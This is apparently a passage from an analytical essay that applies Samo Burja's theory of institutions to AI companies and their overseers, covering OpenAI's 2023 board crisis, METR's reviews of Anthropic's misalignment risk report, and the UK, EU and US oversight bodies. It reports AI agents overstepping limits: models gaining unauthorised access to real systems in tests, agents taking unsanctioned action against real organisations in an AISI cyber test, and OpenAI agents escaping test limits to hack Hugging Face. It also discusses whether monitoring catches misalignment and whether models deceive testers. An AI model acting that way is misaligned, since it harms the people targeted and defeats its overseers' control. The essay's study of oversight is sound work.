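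The same acceleration may support Burja's claim that ideas matter more than compute. Under the usual scaling laws, each drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so progress from compute alone should slow down, and a sudden speed-up suggests better methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of compute explains a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Burja had noticed in 2024 that models were using compute more efficiently.

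But gw's explanation includes scaling up as well as new ideas, and a method that has to be tested at scale is most useful to a company with enough chips to test it. The break may also exaggerate the change, since METR noted on 5 December that two broader measures of capability do not show it. Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If AI starts producing the ideas, companies with more compute will be able to run more AI researchers, and Burja's list of human scientists will be a poorer guide to who is ahead.

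### Building AI and governing it

Burja's test is whether an institution achieves its stated purpose, so none of this settles whether the companies are functional in his sense. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is to ensure that the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI. Both require being able to stop, slow down or change course when the technology is dangerous, as well as building it, and a company can be excellent at building it but poor at changing course.

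### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors tried to exercise that kind of control in 2023. Their non-profit board controlled the for-profit company and answered to no shareholders. The six directors were Altman, the president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Altman held no direct stake in the company, so on paper his power was entirely borrowed from the board.

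On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did. Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and another senior researcher resigned that evening.

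On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board began to negotiate. Altman went to the office on Sunday wearing a guest badge, but the talks failed. The board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

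By the end of Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director to stay.

In a podcast episode of 29 November 2023, the day OpenAI formally reinstated Sam Altman, Burja called Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel live players (Mollman, 2023, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Peter Thiel each tick differently*). The remarks Mollman quotes are about how the three men think. Burja says, for example, that Altman looks for where the enthusiasm is and tries to harness it. The quoted remarks don't cover Altman's dismissal, so the reading that follows applies Burja's theory and is not his own.

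The board took away Altman's job, but he kept the loyalty of the staff, the confidence of investors and an offer from Microsoft, none of which the board had granted. That was owned power, and it got him his job back within five days. The directors' power is harder to classify. It also seems owned, since no employee or investor could dismiss them. They could have refused to leave and kept full legal control, but of a company with hardly any staff. Power that nobody can take away may therefore be of little use if it depends on other people's obedience.

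The board might also have lost through poor execution. Sutskever later testified that he had given the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but the employees who had to choose a side saw none of it. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board might have held on if it had explained itself and lined up a successor in advance. The settlement did keep Altman off the board until March 2024, when a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

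### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders have been able to examine Anthropic's reasoning. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely because the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what went wrong.

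Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

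This is uncomfortable for Anthropic because the best reason to think its models are safe gets weaker with each more capable release. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities could change suddenly with scale. The original Fogbank workers similarly made a good product they did not fully understand.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* similarly concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

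Anthropic's record on correcting itself is better than this might suggest. Over the summer, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and to two flaws in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company described the changes it had made and planned an independent review by METR. But it had already reported both flaws in earlier models and had not managed to train them out.

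Competition makes self-correction harder. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reports that Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model merely because it did not know how to make the model safe. The change is reasonable if rivals would build such a model anyway, but it removes a restraint that did not depend on what rivals did.

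### The resignations of 2026

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) also reported the response of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. His response did little to rebut Coxon, because although he judged current models to be low-risk, he personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

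David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because of his role and because it was not new. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman recalls.

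Two resignations can't tell us what most employees think, since contented people rarely announce that they are staying. But they do show how little one employee can do alone. Coxon and Robinson left separately and got only replies, whereas in 2023 more than 700 people threatened to leave OpenAI together and got their way within two days.

### One ideology or several?

Burja's limit on effective altruists and members of other movements applied only to the staff of his proposed AI DARPA, and his main worry was their loyalty. Labenz, introducing the interview, extended this to AI safety in general and warned that a monoculture could leave blind spots. One of Burja's own examples supports Labenz's version. In imperial Japan it was unpatriotic to suggest that the country could not beat the United States, so a true and vital statement became almost impossible to make. A company whose staff all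 share one view of AI could develop the same problem, whether they believe that AI will probably kill everyone or that the next product has to ship.

Burja also thinks that people who come to AI because it terrifies them can become very good engineers but only middling scientists, since curiosity is what leads people to the truth. Anthropic is an awkward case for this view, because its founders were openly worried about AI and nostalgebraist judges that its models are now improving faster than OpenAI's. Burja could attribute that progress to engineering, but this would mean that engineering is enough to reach the front of the field.

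The case for a shared safety culture is that people under commercial pressure need to know their colleagues will back them when they ask for a delay. The US Navy built such a culture after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Its SUBSAFE programme requires documented proof that every part that keeps the sea out was made and fitted correctly, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it. The sailors and welders had to agree on what counted as proof, but they did not have to share views on politics or the future of humanity.

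AI companies can't copy this easily, because their staff disagree about what the hazard is. Staff who expect models to deceive their testers won't accept a clean test result as proof, and colleagues who don't share that expectation will find them paranoid. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If they do, the remaining staff will be more alike in their views and the least inclined to ask for a delay.

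Companies may find it easier to agree on measurements than on beliefs. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly to propose that companies adopt common limits and pass each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded within two weeks by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on joint measures, even though the two companies' leaders had spent the spring insulting each other. But Kaplan also saw a flaw in the proposal: a company held to a limit on pretraining could get its gains from reinforcement learning instead, as OpenAI did with o3.

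## Can regulators and evaluators oversee AI companies?

If AI companies cannot easily hold back while their rivals keep going, outsiders have to set limits and check on the companies. Burja made only a few remarks about this in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, and he does not seem to have published a fuller view of AI regulation since.

### What Burja has said about regulation

Part of Burja's case against a government AI project was that law depends on a balance between powerful organisations. He called law "the operating protocol between them". He thinks that once a government and the AI companies become partners, pointing out that something they do together is illegal does little good.

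As an example, he said that parts of the US government had got social media platforms to remove posts by hinting at antitrust action. In June 2024, the Supreme Court had rejected a lawsuit over this kind of pressure because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was legal.

Burja also said French diplomats were travelling around Europe to argue against AI regulation, while Belgians and Germans enjoyed imposing it. He credited President Emmanuel Macron and worried about what would happen now that Macron had stepped down. But Macron was still president, although his party had lost ground in an election that summer. And in November 2023, the German government had joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for the most general AI models. The EU's AI Act includes such rules despite their opposition.

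Burja has little faith in agreements that nobody verifies. He said that after the United States and the Soviet Union banned biological weapons, each told its scientists to get to work on them because the other side was probably cheating. The Soviet Union did secretly expand its programme after signing the 1972 treaty, but there is no good evidence that the United States restarted its own. The treaty had no inspectors, so the case is better evidence for inspection than for the idea that everyone cheats.

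Burja has not publicly judged any particular AI regulator. His theory suggests asking whether a regulator has living technical knowledge, whether it has power of its own, and whether it can do something it has not done before. The answers below apply his theory and are not his own.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023, modeled on its pandemic Vaccine Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister. This was a promising start according to Burja's theory, because a founder could choose the people and the rules together.

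AISI had a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), writes in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026. It pays less than AI companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. It has also survived changes in leadership. Adam Beaumont was its director at the end of 2025, and Henry de Zoete was its chief executive a year later.

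The best evidence of living knowledge at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is how it handled a bad mistake. During a routine cyber test in 2026, the AI agents it was testing took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, tightened the security of its tests, and later analysed why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did. The incident is embarrassing for a safety body, but an institution that only followed a script would have struggled to explain it.

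AISI can also do new things. It spent five months building a simulated company network and, unlike in its earlier ones, planted no weakness for a model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows the model's capability rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. AISI already needs a harder test, because the model broke in every time.

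AISI's weakness is its lack of power over AI companies. It tested the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it within days, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Those results supported OpenAI's own judgment that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's framework, but AISI could not have stopped the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI "is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release.

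In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The reason given in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was "Because they're American companies". The White House relented after 17 days. AISI depends on the companies for access, and it turned out that they could grant it only with the White House's consent.

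The British government has since sought firmer powers. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower measure for learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with legislation and a consultation to follow. Even a broad power would be hard to use against an American company, because the obvious penalty, shutting its models out of Britain, would also hurt the British businesses that rely on them.

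The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator separate from AISI that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). One advantage of separation is that companies may tell AISI's researchers things they would not tell an official who could fine them.

People also move between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Burja worries about this kind of closeness, although a government that hired no one with industry ties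 would have trouble finding people who understand AI.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, which took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, that would be about $390 million. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Office uses them.

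This is owned power in relation to Washington, because the White House cannot simply withdraw it. European lawmakers can still weaken or delay it. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. The EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products to August 2028, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

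The Office's knowledge is harder to judge. It had about 125 staff in 2025, but only some were technical, and they were responsible for the whole Act. The Office relied on independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write its most original piece of work, a code of practice for the most capable models. They consulted about a thousand participants and finished in July 2025, two months late. The Office depended on outsiders for expertise, much as AISI depends on them for access. That is a sensible way to write a code, but the Office's staff will have to apply it after the experts have left.

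OpenAI sent the Office an incident report in 2026. Companies that signed the code, including OpenAI, agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Britain has no such requirement for AI companies. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Onwurah had to ask the minister what reporting rules applied.

But receiving a report is easy, so to apply Burja's theory we would look at what the staff did next. A dead player would check that the form was complete and file it, while a live player would test the company's explanation and perhaps change what it asked of other companies.

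### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The United States relies mostly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Burja would probably see this as copying an institution's visible parts first, although a month's gap does little harm if the standards turn out to be good.

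An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so it gave nobody new power or knowledge.

The government has technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI in July. But it has no law specifying when officials may stop a release, and the White House has instead used informal influence. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, and that they had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

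Informal influence is quick, and in September it reached as far as London. But Burja complained about the same kind of influence in the case of social media. Nobody can appeal against a request, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse one.

Three proposals in Congress would replace requests with rules, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, the most direct way to give officials current knowledge.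 Under Burja's theory, an important risk would be that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the company does. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

Unlike a new regulator, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, has decades of expertise but little authority over private research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026), The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

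The companies replied on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. Not announcing a pause isn't quite the same as refusing one, and they may have agreed to more in private. Still, this looks like the balance Burja wants, with companies strong enough to answer back.

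The balance did not necessarily produce a good decision. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA has its own reasons for wanting secrecy, since a code-breaking agency can use weaknesses that nobody repairs.

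### Other explanations for weak oversight

Burja would look for missing founders and lost knowledge, while Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, puts more of the blame on procedure. In *Recoding America* (2023), she argues that rules accumulate because officials get into trouble for breaking a rule but seldom for following every rule and delivering nothing. At California's unemployment office, she met a claims worker who still called himself the new guy after 17 years because learning the whole system took even longer.

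Burja could use the same man as evidence of a tradition close to dying. Pahlka points to an earlier cause, the number of rules, because the knowledge would be easier to pass on if there were fewer. She would cut procedure, hire more technical staff, and involve the people who run a programme in writing the policy behind it. On her view, a new AI regulator with the usual hiring and purchasing rules would soon be as slow as the old agencies.

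Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more worried about speed. In his essays *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that AI will strengthen companies and private citizens faster than it strengthens the state. A court that can handle today's lawsuits might not cope once AI makes them almost free to file. He wants deep changes to administrative law so that agencies can adopt AI quickly. He also favours close monitoring of the leading AI companies, which he thinks even people who doubt the value of most AI regulation should support. His argument doesn't depend on institutions having decayed, since an agency that worked as well as it did in 1960 would struggle too.

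Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, questions whether slowness in government is a fault. He argues that democratic government is meant to be reactive, because officials who act before a problem is visible have to guess what it will be and impose that guess on people who never agreed to it. A government that Burja would call a dead player may therefore be working as intended. For AI, Ball has proposed that the government license private bodies to set and check safety standards. Companies that joined would get some protection from lawsuits, and a body that did its job badly could lose its licence. Like this kind of scheme, the White House Accord uses outside auditors, but it has neither the licences nor the legal protection.

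American drug regulation offers some support for Ball. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed about a hundred people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to require safety tests before a sale, and its inspectors could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress required proof of safety the next year. This response was quick and lasting, but it came after the deaths, and reacting works only if the first disaster is small enough to learn from.

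The same case is good evidence for a simpler explanation, that weak regulators mostly lack legal authority. The FDA's inspectors were already competent in 1937, and the change in 1938 was to the law. Britain and the EU now provide a rough comparison for AI. If authority matters most, the EU's AI Office should begin to get information and changes from companies that Britain's AISI cannot, even though AISI seems to have the stronger technical staff. If the AI Office has the powers but still cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one, Burja's emphasis on knowledge will look more plausible.

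The best way to test the effect of procedure is to remove it. AISI's parent taskforce could recruit faster than an ordinary department, and the institute it became is the most technically impressive of these bodies. That supports Pahlka, but the taskforce also had a founder, strong political backing and an interesting new subject, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

Lost knowledge explains AI oversight least well of the three, because most governments never had the knowledge. The companies developed it, and Burja says even their scientists disagree about why the models work. His theory applies better to what happens next. If AISI's present experts leave and their successors can only rerun the old tests, its tradition will have died. Anyone could check by asking the new staff to build a harder test and explain why it is harder.

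The White House deadlines allow an earlier check if people say beforehand what they would count as evidence. If the standards come late because officials could not get them through their own reviews, that supports Pahlka's explanation. If the standards come on time and a company ignores them without penalty, the problem is a lack of legal authority. If the companies comply, but auditors with full access approve a model in which METR or AISI soon finds a serious problem, the auditors did not know enough to do the job.
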